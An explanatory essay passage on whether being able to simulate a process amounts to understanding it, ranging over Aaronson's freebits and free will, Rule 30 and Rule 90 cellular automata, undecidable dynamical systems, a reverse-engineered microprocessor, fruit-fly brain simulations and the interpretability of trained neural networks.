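Known physics supplies probabilities for almost everything, so Aaronson looks for an exception in the initial state of the universe. The laws of physics describe how the universe changes, but no known law specifies the state it began in. Some microscopic systems, which he calls *freebits*, might have carried part of that initial state to the present without anything larger recording it. A predictor couldn't learn a freebit's state by inspecting it, because quantum mechanics doesn't allow an unknown state to be copied, and measuring it reveals only a little and destroys the rest. A freebit could then influence a decision through an ordinary chain of events.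 For example, a photon could reach the brain and disturb a few molecules near a channel in the wall of a nerve cell, causing that cell to fire and then others.

An observer must be unable to calculate even the probabilities of what the photon will do. A photon from a laser doesn't qualify, because an observer could have examined the laser beforehand and calculated them. Aaronson considers the faint radiation left over from the early universe, which reaches us constantly, but finds two problems with it. The radiation was emitted about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, and an observer might have been able to calculate the probabilities by examining the hot matter that emitted it. Also, the radiation doesn't reach the bottom of a deep mine, so a person there would apparently lose their freedom until they returned to the surface.

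Aaronson considers it a strength of the picture that evidence could refute it. It would be wrong if scientists learned to predict people as accurately as comets, or if they could trace every microscopic influence on the brain to some larger object that an observer could have measured first. It would also be wrong if microscopic events took too long to affect a decision (a year, say, rather than ten seconds), or if they left other traces from which a machine could read off the result. Aaronson is sceptical of the picture himself, but defends it as a consistent possibility that present science doesn't exclude.

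This resembles the physics that Nozick's choices without probabilities would need, except that Aaronson accepts that mechanical laws govern everything after the beginning. Given the full initial state, those laws would yield definite probabilities for Steve's decision, but no observer can find out what that state was. In a program for Steve, freebits would be like numbers that the user has to type in. The program exists and would give the right probabilities if somebody typed the right numbers, but nobody can discover them. Steve's choice would then meet the simulation standard on the existence reading and fail any reading that requires us to be able to run the program for him. Nozick's choices fail on either kind of reading, because he denies that there are any probabilities to find.

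Nozick and Aaronson also disagree about where the freedom comes from. In Nozick's account, Steve gives his reasons their weight. Aaronson traces the freedom to a freebit, which is left over from the Big Bang and happens to reach Steve's brain, though he says that the brain still makes the decision. His proposal explains how a choice could escape prediction, but it doesn't explain what makes the choice Steve's.

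### From "cannot be simulated" to "does not exist"

The worry about free choice is that if no machine can simulate it, we don't understand it. Among the accounts above, this threatens only Nozick's, the lawless kind of agent causation and, if simulation requires mechanism match, perhaps the other kind too. Concluding that there are no free choices at all would take a further step.

For those accounts, the step from "cannot be simulated" to "cannot be understood" simply applies the simulation standard. The general argument for the standard was that anyone who can't write the program must be missing some of the steps, which is reasonable when the steps exist. But if nothing fixes Steve's choice or its probability, someone who can't say what fixes them isn't missing anything. We don't call physicists ignorant because they can't say why a uranium atom decayed at 3.40 rather than 3.10. We could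 still know which options Steve had, which reasons he saw for each, and why either choice would have made sense.

A defender of the standard can answer that this is an understanding of everything except the choice. Physicists at least know the atom's half-life, but here the account stops where we want to know what Steve contributed. The complaint is reasonable, but it doesn't depend on the standard, since van Inwagen raises it with his replays without mentioning computers.

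Concluding that free will does not exist because it cannot be understood is a mistake unless everything real is intelligible to us. There were two high tides a day long before anyone knew why. In the *Author's Preface to the French Translation* of *An Essay on Free Will*, excerpted online in 2024, van Inwagen writes that no philosopher understands free will, and leaves open whether anyone ever could. He still believes in it, because we are morally responsible for some of what we do and he thinks responsibility requires it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if responsibility requires a special kind of indeterminism, and we have no good evidence that this indeterminism exists, we risk injustice whenever we blame someone.

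A better argument for the last step is that the description of a free choice contradicts itself, so nothing could fit it, just as nothing could be a round square. That would explain both why nobody can program such a choice and why there are none. McCall and Lowe wrote their paper to show that the libertarian idea is consistent, and van Inwagen's replays are the main reason to doubt that it is. But failure to write a program doesn't establish a contradiction. No program can print the digits of most real numbers, and mathematicians don't conclude that those numbers don't exist.

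Someone who wants to exempt free choice from the simulation standard can also appeal to Nozick's suggestion that we understand such choices by making them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many philosophers find it incredible that the experience of choosing could also show our choices to be undetermined, because we could then learn something about the laws of physics by noticing how it feels to act. McCarthy and Lloyd also offer rival explanations of the feeling that our choices are open. Anyone who decides by comparing possible actions will represent all of them as open, and the result will seem open until the end to anyone who can't foresee it. Both would be true of a deterministic machine that could report on its own deliberations.

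Steve does have a good view of his own reasons. He may know that the money hardly mattered and that he would have stayed if his father had asked, so he can answer some what-if questions that nobody else can. This is real understanding, and he may have it without being able to write a program. But it concerns the parts of his decision that a two-stage program could also contain. If only the chooser can understand some further part, Steve can't pass that understanding on, and his father could learn every reason Steve had and still not understand why he left.

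## Whether some processes can be understood only by running them

Philosophers disagree about what happens when Steve decides, so it is hard to tell whether the difficulty comes from the choice itself or from their descriptions of it. Some other processes have rules that fit on one line, but the only known way to find out what they will do is to run them. Because we know exactly how these processes work, they are a clearer test of how understanding relates to simulation.

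### Two rules for a row of cells

A one-dimensional cellular automaton is a row of cells that all change state together, step by step. In the simplest kind, each cell is 0 or 1, and its next state depends only on its present state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of states, and a rule gives the middle cell's next state for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram, who began to study them in the early 1980s, numbered each rule by reading its eight results as a binary number:

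```
left, middle, right   111  110  101  100  011  010  001  000
Rule 90                0    1    0    1    1    0    1    0
Rule 30                0    0    0    1    1    1    1    0
```

Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if its two neighbours differ and 0 if they are the same. This operation is the exclusive-or, written ⊕. Under Rule 30, the next state is left ⊕ (middle or right), where "or" gives 1 if at least one of the two cells is 1. Here is what each rule does to a single 1, with dots for 0s:

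```
step   Rule 90      Rule 30
0      ....1....    ....1....
1      ...1.1...    ...111...
2      ..1...1..    ..11..1..
3      .1.1.1.1.    .11.1111.
4      1.......1    11..1...1
```

Rule 90 has a shortcut. Call five neighbouring cells a, b, c, d and e. After one step, b has become a ⊕ c and d has become c ⊕ e. After two steps, the middle cell is therefore

(a ⊕ c) ⊕ (c ⊕ e) = a ⊕ e

because c ⊕ c is always 0. Two steps of Rule 90 are thus the same as one step of a rule that looks two places away instead of one. Applying the argument again to this wider rule gives four steps and four places, and ten doublings give 1,024 of each. Far from any edge, a cell's state after 1,024 steps is the exclusive-or of the two cells that were 1,024 places away at the start. Working this out by running the rule would take 1,024², or about a million, updates of single cells.

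The shortcut works for other numbers of steps too. Since 1,000 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, six jumps cover 1,000 steps, and the result depends on 2⁶ = 64 starting cells. We can also answer what-if questions immediately, because changing any other starting cell would make no difference.

The "or" in Rule 30 prevents this cancellation. Wolfram (2019) points out in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* that the rule amounts to adding the three cells and the product of the last two, then making the new cell 1 if the total is odd and 0 if it is even. Without that product it would be Rule 150, which has shortcuts much like Rule 90's.

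Wolfram offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about the column of cells below the starting 1. Does it ever begin to repeat? Are 0s and 1s equally common in the long run? Does finding the nth entry take at least on the order of n steps? The first billion entries don't settle into a repeating pattern, and 500,025,038 of them are 1s.

A shortcut like Rule 90's would answer the third question, but nobody had found one by the autumn of 2026. The *Rule 30* page of Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler, a project on these problems, listed all three questions as open that October. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) gives formulas that produce an entry quickly from a suitable description of its diagonal. But somebody must first construct that description, and the paper does not establish whether this can be done quickly. In *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports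 of Rules 30, 86 and 135*, Nersissian (2026) proved that the diagonals repeat with periods that grow without limit inward from either edge, but this leaves the centre column undecided.

We can still work out some facts about Rule 30 without running it. Flipping a cell's left neighbour always flips the cell's next state, because that neighbour enters the rule only through the exclusive-or. Flipping the starting cell exactly 1,024 places to the left always flips the cell's state after 1,024 steps, because that starting cell can affect it only through the left neighbour at every step. Exactly half of all possible starting rows therefore lead to a 1. No comparable shortcut is known for the other 2,048 starting cells that might affect the result. Wolfram notes that it is also unclear what such averages imply for the row that starts with a single 1.

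### Irreducible processes and weak emergence

Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method finds its outcome with appreciably less work than the process itself takes. He strongly suspects that Rule 30 is irreducible. Proving it would require ruling out every faster program, which mathematicians can rarely do. Most of the limits they have proved on how fast a program can be are weak, such as that it needs enough time to read its input.

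The lack of a known shortcut is not strong evidence that none exists, either. Until the 1990s, people assumed that nobody could compute a digit of π without computing all the earlier ones. Simon Plouffe found a way to do it in 1995, although his method still takes at least about n steps to compute the nth digit.

An irreducible process can't be a counterexample to the simulation standard, because calling a process irreducible means that running it is about the best anyone can do to predict its outcome, which assumes that someone can run it. Irreducibility does raise the question of whether running a process is a way of understanding it or only what we do when we can't understand it.

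The philosopher Mark Bedau built a definition of emergence around such cases. In 1997 he called a large-scale fact about a system *weakly emergent* if one can derive it from the system's small-scale rules and starting conditions, but only by simulation. For example, in the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a square grid, one pattern of five cells keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles down. The rules and the five cells determine this number, but it isn't obvious from them, and people found it by running the pattern.

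Bedau's definition has the same weakness as Wolfram's. Before anyone noticed the cancellation in Rule 90, its state after 1,024 steps might have looked weakly emergent too. If "only by simulation" means that no shortcut exists, we can rarely be sure that anything is weakly emergent. If it means that nobody has found a shortcut, a fact could stop being emergent when someone finds one.

Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, distinguishes two ways of succeeding at a task. A system has a better *grasp* of the task if it reaches the same results with less work and no extra information, so someone who uses the shortcut for Rule 90 has a good grasp of it. *Grind* is success that takes a lot of work, such as performing a million updates of Rule 30 to find the value of one cell.

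Running a process step by step can still lead to understanding if it produces something that people can reuse. A contributor to the Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler project looked at a picture of Rule 30 and noticed that triangles of 0s appear along its right edge, one in every second row. The project then found that this happens because each diagonal parallel to that edge repeats with a period that is a power of two, so it regularly returns to the 0 it started from. The pattern was discovered by running the rule, but the explanation also holds for rows that nobody will ever compute.

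The millionth entry of the centre column is different, because nobody could take in the full list of updates that led to it. A program can print that list, which is in a sense a complete explanation, but the only way to learn what would have happened with another starting row might be to run the program again. By de Regt's test, we would know the entry without understanding why it has that value. But if Rule 30 is irreducible, there is no much shorter calculation of the entry, so we haven't missed a better explanation by running the program. We would have to run it even though we understand how the process works as well as anyone could.

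### Simpler rules at a larger scale

Some people conclude, more pessimistically, that irreducible processes are beyond understanding. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld tested a way around this in their 2004 paper *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. They explain that physicists seldom want every detail of a system. They therefore looked for *coarse-grainings*, which sum up each block of cells in a single larger cell and discard the rest of the information. A coarse-graining succeeds if the larger cells follow a rule of their own.

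Rule 146 is a good example. It turns a cell into a 1 if the three cells above are 111, 100 or 001, and its patterns look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of three and counted a block as 1 only if all three cells were 1. The blocks then follow Rule 128, under which a cell stays 1 only if it and both neighbours are 1:

```
run Rule 146 for 3 steps, then sum up the blocks
  =  sum up the blocks, then run Rule 128 for 1 step
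```

We can see why from the rule. The end cell of a run of 1s has a 1 on one side and a 0 on the other, so it becomes 0, while cells inside the run stay 1. Each run therefore loses one cell from each end at every step, so a run of nine shrinks to three in three steps. New 1s appear elsewhere, but never three in a row. So someone who can't predict the small-scale pattern can still predict exactly when each long run will disappear.

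Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 exceptions were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the versions of these that swap left with right, 0 with 1, or both. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that their computers were too slow. The number of ways to sum up a block grows extremely fast with its size, and for blocks of seven cells it is 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, wrote a program that abandons unpromising candidates early, and used it on a laptop to search for matches among the 256 rules with blocks of up to seven cells. They found 56 new pairs in which one rule coarse-grains to another, but no coarse-graining for any of the 16 rules. Whether those rules have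 one is still unknown.

The figure of 240 is less impressive than it sounds, because some coarse-grainings reveal very little. Rule 110, for example, can carry out any computation given the right starting row. Under this rule, the sequence 01010 can occur in the starting row but never afterwards. One coarse-graining counts a block as 1 only when it reads 01010, so every block after the starting row is 0. This result is perfectly predictable but dull, and Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call it trivial.

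Israeli and Goldenfeld also treat Rule 110 as the only one of the 256 that anyone has proved irreducible. Wolfram is more careful about what its universality shows. Universality guarantees that any given computation can be performed from some starting row, but doesn't establish how much work a particular result takes. A better example is a universal automaton with 14 states per cell, designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik. Israeli and Goldenfeld filled in the parts of its rule that the designers had left open, then replaced each pair of cells with a single cell that had only four possible states. This coarse version never changes. It represents three kinds of lasting structure in the original and omits the complicated activity around them.

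These examples show that a process can be irreducible and still be understandable. The opposite view assumes that understanding a process requires predicting all of its details, and we don't normally require this. Boltzmann's account of gas pressure, for instance, ignores the paths of individual molecules, and there are roughly 10²⁵ molecules in an office according to *Prediction* (2010). Irreducibility is best treated as a property of a question about a process, not of the whole process, because one process can raise both hard and easy questions.

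The easy questions aren't necessarily the ones we care about. It is easy to work out whether Rule 146's long runs survive, but there is no known shortcut for working out the centre column of Rule 30.

### Easy steps with an undecidable future

Working out what Rule 30 does may take a lot of computation, but enough computation will give the answer. In 1990 the physicist Cristopher Moore described systems for which no amount of computation is sure to be enough. In one kind, a point jumps around inside a square, and simple arithmetic determines each jump. The point's two coordinates store the tape of a Turing machine. The binary digits of x are the symbols in the machine's current cell and the cells to its right, and the digits of y are the symbols to its left, starting with the nearest.

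Suppose the current square and the two to its right contain 1, 0 and 1, and the nearest square on the left contains 1, with 0s everywhere else. In binary, x is 0.101 and y is 0.1, which in ordinary decimals are 0.625 and 0.5. The machine now replaces the 1 it is reading with a 0 and moves right. The first digit of x disappears, the other digits move up one place, and the new 0 goes to the front of y:

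x → 2x − 1 = 0.25

y → y/2 = 0.25

Other instructions change the arithmetic slightly, and a few extra regions can represent the machine's internal state. The point's position always determines which formula applies next. A pocket calculator could compute any one step if it had room for all the digits.

If the point's motion simulates a universal Turing machine, the point enters a certain region of the square exactly when the machine stops. No program can correctly predict for every starting point whether this will happen, because no program can tell for every input whether the machine will stop. Moore showed that nearly any question about the system's long-run behaviour is undecidable in this way, and that a particle moving in three dimensions under suitable forces could behave like this too.

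This limit is stronger than that of ordinary chaos, in which small errors in measuring the start grow until they ruin the forecast. Here we can't get the answer even if we know the start exactly. But the construction depends on that exactness, because each move to the right doubles any error in x. A disturbance in the fiftieth digit reaches the first digit after 49 such moves, so a real particle would soon stop following the Turing machine if anything disturbed it.

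Moore's systems easily meet the simulation standard, since a program can compute the point's position after any given number of steps. But the program can't in general determine what the point will do over the whole infinite future. By the Church-Turing thesis, this limit applies to every exact method that a patient clerk could follow, so another kind of understanding would help only if it went beyond such methods. The limit rules out only a method that works in all cases. If the point returns to exactly where it was before, for example, it will repeat the same loop forever.

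### A wave that no program can follow

The wave equation describes how disturbances such as sound spread. In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved that a wave obeying this equation can start in a form that a program can compute to any desired accuracy, and later take a value that no program can compute in this way.

A simplified example shows how this is possible. Take a wave that looks the same in every direction from a central point. It starts with height f(r) at distance r from the centre, is momentarily at rest, and then travels one metre per second. Part of it converges on the centre, where its height after t seconds is

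u(t) = f(t) + t × f′(t)

Here f′ is the slope of the starting wave. So after one second, the height at the centre is the starting height one metre away plus the starting slope there. The slope causes the trouble, because a ripple too low to change the height much can still be steep.

Number all the programs that take no input and run them side by side, giving each a little time in turn. Whenever one stops, add a ripple to the starting wave. If the kth program to stop is number n, the ripple is

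2⁻ⁿ × 2⁻ᵏ × sin(2ᵏ(r − 1))

near r = 1, and fades out smoothly elsewhere. Its height is at most 2⁻ⁿ⁻ᵏ, so later ripples hardly matter to the height of the wave, and the first 30 give it to within a billionth of a metre. At r = 1 each ripple has height 0, but its slope is 2⁻ⁿ, which doesn't depend on k. Program number 3 might run for a trillion years before it stops, and its ripple would still add an eighth to the slope.

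The height at the centre after one second is therefore the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over every n for which program n eventually stops. Its nth binary digit is 1 if program n stops and 0 if it doesn't. A program that could compute this height to any accuracy could determine which programs stop, and no program can do that.

There are good reasons to doubt that this could happen in nature. The ripples get shorter as well as lower, and from about the 36th on, they are shorter than an atom is wide. The wave equation for sound describes the average motion of huge numbers of molecules, so it doesn't apply to ripples that short. Nobody could prepare the starting wave or measure the result precisely enough to check it.

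The result also depends on what counts as computing a wave. Pour-El and Richards showed that the effect disappears if we measure differences between waves by their energy, which depends on slopes. By that measure, the starting wave in the example isn't computable, and every wave that starts out computable stays so. Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong similarly showed in 2002 that a program can compute the later heights if it receives the slopes of the starting wave as well as its heights.

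The example therefore does little to challenge the simulation standard if the standard covers only actual physical processes. If it covers every process that we can describe exactly, however, the wave looks like a counterexample. We know why the wave reaches the height it does, and we can answer what-if questions about it. For example, if program 3 stops, leaving out its ripple would make the centre exactly an eighth of a metre lower. But Nielsen's version of the standard requires a program that can compute the height to whatever accuracy we ask for, and no such program exists.

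A defender of the standard could weaken it to count either of two programs as a simulation. The first adds the ripples one at a time and prints heights that climb towards the right one, but we can never learn from it how close they are. The second prints the right height to six digits, if that is all we want, but we have no general way to tell which program does this. A standard that accepted either would require very little. It seems better to restrict the standard to processes that could occur in nature, or to admit that the wave is an exception.

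No program can simulate Nozick's free choices, because nothing fixes their outcome or its probability. But no program can simulate the wave either, even though its starting form and a simple equation fix its height completely. So a proof that no program could simulate Steve's decision wouldn't show that the decision was undetermined, let alone free.

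## Whether an exact working copy is enough for understanding

Many processes, unlike the wave, already have a program that simulates them, and sometimes the program is an exact copy. These cases test the "if" claim, that being able to simulate a process is enough for understanding it. The tide table counts against this claim, but a defender can answer that the table matches only the output. An exact copy also matches the mechanism, part by part, so the defender can't give that answer here.

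### A chip with Donkey Kong transistors

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied an exact copy of the MOS 6502, a processor that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. A group called Visual6502 had dissolved the casings of several chips, photographed the silicon, and identified 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) and the connections between them. The group's simulator computes the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire accurately enough to run the original games.

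Jonas and Kording simulated a chip running ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play, so they recorded the chip while each game started up. They treated the transistors as neurons and applied the methods neuroscientists use on brains. They could check the results on a chip because, as Jonas told Science News in *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, "we understand it on every level".

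Engineering students learn to describe this chip as a hierarchy. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers (small stores that hold one number each). The part that does arithmetic contains adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether their methods would lead anyone towards this description.

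"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" begins with a chip's wiring diagram. A program that grouped transistors by their connections found several apparent types, including some that hold a value between ticks of the clock and some that mostly invert a signal. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups didn't show how the parts work together.

They then disabled the transistors one at a time by jamming each in the "on" position, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 each stopped two games, and 186 each stopped only one. Jonas and Kording say it would be grossly misleading to conclude that the chip has transistors specifically for Donkey Kong.

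An adder shows how this can happen. In binary, 0101 + 0010 = 0111 requires no carrying, but 0111 + 0001 = 1000 requires three carries. If a broken transistor stopped the adder from carrying, the first sum would still be correct, but the second would come out as 0110. A game that needed only sums of the first kind while starting up would still start, and another game might not, even though the transistor isn't specific to either game.

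Neuroscientists also draw tuning curves, which show how a neuron's activity varies with something outside it, such as the brightness of a light. Jonas and Kording plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors responded strongly to particular brightnesses. Jonas and Kording displayed five of these, and knew that none was directly involved in setting the pixel's brightness.

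Other methods gave similarly mixed results. Averaging the activity in small regions produced rhythms much like those of a brain, but on the chip they are by-products of the computation. Jonas and Kording also tested whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's future activity. This method correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but when the chip ran Pitfall it failed to detect the accumulator's effect on the registers. They then reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns and compared these with 25 known signals. Some patterns followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. They considered this interesting but not much help in explaining how the chip processes information.

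In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested neuroscience methods on a simulated chip. Their data had no gaps or noise, and they could repeat any experiment exactly. They could also rerun the program to see what would happen if any transistor were disabled, and they did so thousands of times. They concluded that even unlimited data isn't enough for understanding.

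### Whether they used the wrong tools

In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster objects that Jonas and Kording left out a method neuroscientists use, stimulating small groups of cells directly and observing the effects. In a processor, someone could vary the voltages on one transistor and learn that it is a switch, do the same with a handful and recognise a logic gate, and then move on to a circuit the size of an adder. Combined with the wiring diagram, this might lead to the hierarchy that engineers know.

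Jonas and Kording would largely agree. They write that disabling transistors would have told them more if they had controlled exactly which instructions the chip was carrying out, and that they could have looked for adders if they had known that processors contain them. They think neuroscientists could understand the chip, but not with present approaches. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) likewise holds that the study had all the data it needed but lacked a theory of which structures do which jobs. Brown (2014) had made the same point in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, with a story about a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred hammer-damaged computers and works out which parts are necessary for which functions.

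This objection weakens the "if" claim more than it weakens Jonas and Kording's argument. Better tools and theories would be applied to the same copy, so the copy can't be what separates understanding the chip from not understanding it. Engineers also understood the 6502 long before Visual6502 photographed it, because people had designed it module by module.

People can fail to understand even a small network that they have full access to. *Neural system prediction and identification challenge* describes a trial in which 20 experienced scientists received the complete wiring and activity of small simulated networks and could probe them. Only one came close to working out what any of the networks did, by studying the table of connections of a seven-neuron network before looking at its activity. The same strategy failed on the other networks.

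A better criticism is that a chip is an unusually hard case for these methods. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, points out that engineers deliberately keep the levels of a computer separate, so that someone who writes a game needn't think about transistors. Unsurprisingly, then, single transistors have no clear relation to a game. Brains change gradually through development and learning, in ways that depend on how the whole system is doing, and their neurons more often track things in the outside world. The essay makes the same claim about trained neural networks. If this criticism is right, we shouldn't assume that the methods do as badly on brains.

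### A simulated fly that did explain something

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) learned more from a much less exact copy in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. They simulated 127,400 neurons of a fruit fly's brain using its connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses (connections) between them. They also used predictions of which chemical each neuron releases, because the chemical determines whether the neuron excites or inhibits those it connects to.

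Every simulated neuron follows the same rules. Let v be its voltage in millivolts and g the input it is receiving, with time in milliseconds. Then

dv/dt = (g − (v + 52)) / 20

dg/dt = −g / 5

Without input, the voltage settles at −52. When a connected neuron fires, g jumps by 0.275 for each synapse between the two neurons, up if the connection is excitatory and down if it is inhibitory. If the voltage reaches −45, the neuron fires and its voltage returns to −52. The size of the jump was the only number Shiu and colleagues were free to choose. The rest came from earlier research.

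Under these equations, a single jump raises the voltage by at most 0.157 times the size of the jump. A resting neuron fires only if its voltage rises by 7 millivolts. Each synapse adds 0.275 millivolts to the jump, so one incoming spike would have to arrive through about 7/(0.157 × 0.275), or 162, synapses. Weaker connections can make the neuron fire only if several spikes arrive close together.

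Shiu and colleagues first activated the neurons that taste sugar. This made MN9 fire, a motor neuron that helps a living fly extend its proboscis to feed. MN9 fired in every simulation with the correct connection strengths, but in only one of 100 when they shuffled the strengths at random, so the result depended on the actual wiring of a fly.

They then tested the model's predictions on living flies, often by using light to switch particular neurons on or off. Of 164 predictions, 91% were correct. That figure slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because 106 of the predictions came from a survey of cell types, most of which have no effect on the proboscis. The model predicted that 11 of these types would make a fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. Of the 95 it predicted would not, 4 did. So the model was right about 101 types, but answering "no" every time would have been right for 92.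 Without the survey, 84% of the model's predictions were correct.

One of its better predictions concerned a little-understood group of taste neurons that earlier research had linked to an attraction to weak salt. In the model, these neurons made MN9 less active but couldn't silence it when the taste of sugar was strong. In living flies, switching on these neurons likewise reduced their response to weak sugar water but didn't stop their response to strong sugar water, whereas switching on the neurons for bitter tastes stopped both.

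Shiu and colleagues also used the model to find a possible explanation. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, the first with 103 synapses and the second with 78. But the model predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly, and experiments confirmed this. They traced the difference to three neurons that the second group also excites and that probably inhibit the grooming neuron. When they silenced those three in the model, the second group activated the grooming neuron. They hadn't yet tried this in living flies.

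Silencing neurons one at a time is much like disabling transistors one at a time. It worked better here partly because Shiu and colleagues studied one simple behaviour with a known input and output, whereas the chip carries out many different operations while it starts a game. The explanation of the grooming result also involves only three of the 127,400 neurons, which makes it short enough to understand without the model. People found that explanation with the model's help, but they had to ask the right question first.

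The model's errors were useful too. It wrongly predicted that a cell type called Phantom would not affect feeding, probably because neurons in the model fire only if something excites them, so switching on an inhibitory neuron has no effect when the others are quiet. Another type, Usnea, mattered in living flies but not in the model, which led Shiu and colleagues to suspect that it communicates through slower chemical signals that the model leaves out. A genetic experiment supported this.

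### Virtual animals in 2026

In September 2026 researchers at the Janelia research campus, Google and elsewhere published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord (Januszewski and Jain, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map*, 2026). It contains about 166,700 neurons (Popular AI, *Fruit fly brain AI is real*, 2026). Manual proofreading alone took 44 person-years, according to the Chinese news report *果蝇版黑客帝国来了* (新智元, 2026). Two days after the map was published, a graduate student using the AI model GPT-6 Astra had a simulation of the mapped neurons steering a fly in the game Minecraft.

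Other people soon made demonstrations of the fly brain playing Doom and Beat Saber. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined those whose source code was available and found that most lacked a complete loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber demonstration said that it was overtrained on one track and couldn't play others. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) credits a virtual fly that the company Eon Systems showed in March with "91% behavior accuracy", but the figure appears to come from tests by Shiu and colleagues, which mostly concerned the effects of particular neurons and not how well a virtual fly moves.

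Convincing movement can be almost no evidence that a virtual animal's brain is right. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring of a legless roundworm to a simulated fly's body. They trained a neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements, and the simulated body walked very much like a fly. By their own account, this taught them nothing about either animal. The training had made up for a brain from the wrong species. The feeding model had no trained network between the brain and its output, so shuffling the connections ruined the result. Anyone who builds a virtual animal can run a similar check by swapping in the wrong wiring and seeing whether the behaviour persists.

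In November 2026, Mason McGill of Janelia presented a model that also relies on machine learning. According to the Chinese news report *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), McGill's team connected the fly's wiring to all 96 of its leg muscles and to thousands of sensory bristles and other receptors. When the team prompted the virtual fly to turn, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord showed activity patterns like those of living flies. Activating these neurons while the virtual fly walked forwards also made it turn. These results are better evidence than realistic walking would be that the model shares the fly's mechanism, because they concern what happens between input and output.

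The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since the 1980s. Henry (2026) notes in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* that people still argue about what the wiring does and why. Part of the difficulty is that a wiring diagram isn't yet a simulation. Shiu and colleagues cite research on the worm in which the connections alone predicted the spread of activity poorly, apparently because its neurons also signal to each other outside their synapses. Biologists who study single cells have a similar problem. *A dynamical perspective* compares them to neuroscientists studying a microprocessor, and says that explicitly modeling entire networks of interacting genes is unlikely to be feasible.

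### Networks that anyone can run

Artificial neural networks have no such gaps. A trained network is a list of numbers and a short program for using them. Here is a tiny one that takes two inputs, x and y:

```
h1 = max(0, x + y)
h2 = max(0, x + y − 1)
output = h1 − 2 × h2
```

The expression max(0, …) replaces any negative number with 0. If each input is 0 or 1, the output is the exclusive-or from Rule 90, which is 1 only when the inputs differ. Anyone with these three lines can run the network, change any number and run it again. For instance, changing the 2 to a 1 makes the output 1 when both inputs are 1, so the network computes "or" instead.

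Another network of the same form gives the same four answers:

```
h1 = max(0, x − y)
h2 = max(0, y − x)
output = h1 + h2
```

The first network adds the inputs and corrects the total if it is more than 1. The second finds the distance between the inputs. Their outputs can differ on inputs outside the original four. If x is 2 and y is 0, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 2.

So there are three things to know about a network. Its *architecture* is the form of the calculation, here two inputs, two intermediate numbers and one output. Its *training procedure* is the method that set the numbers, usually through many small adjustments that reduce the network's errors on examples. Its *learned algorithm* is how the trained network gets its answers, such as by finding the distance between the inputs. People choose the architecture and the training procedure, and the code for both can be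 quite short. But we can't work out the learned algorithm from them, because training the same architecture on the same four examples could have produced either network.

When a model has only a few numbers, we can work out the algorithm it has learned by reading them. A large language model is built from similar calculations but has billions or even trillions of numbers, and people mostly don't know what algorithm it has learned. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) noted that researchers know all of an artificial network's connections, the behaviour of every neuron, the learning rule and every training example, but it still treated what it would mean to understand such a network as an open question.

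Being able to simulate a process is not enough for understanding it. Anyone with the files and enough hardware can run even the largest trained networks. If a network picks its words partly at random, they can reproduce its choices by reusing the same seed. But nobody understands how the largest networks produce their answers.

Henry distinguishes two things people may mean when they call AI a black box: that they can't look inside, or that nobody has finished understanding what is inside. The first is true of an outsider who can only send messages to a company's model, but not of anyone who holds the files. This argument requires a copy of the model, which such an outsider doesn't have, and it concerns only the second meaning.

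### Whether the networks are really not understood

Researchers and laboratories generally say that they don't fully understand their models. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, report that AI's creators admit this and connect it with their inability to fully control what they have made. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) says that researchers can measure, replicate and manipulate everything inside a language model, but that the field studying these mechanisms has little agreement on its basic concepts. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks towards more immediate safety problems, a change it would hardly have needed to make if it already understood its models.

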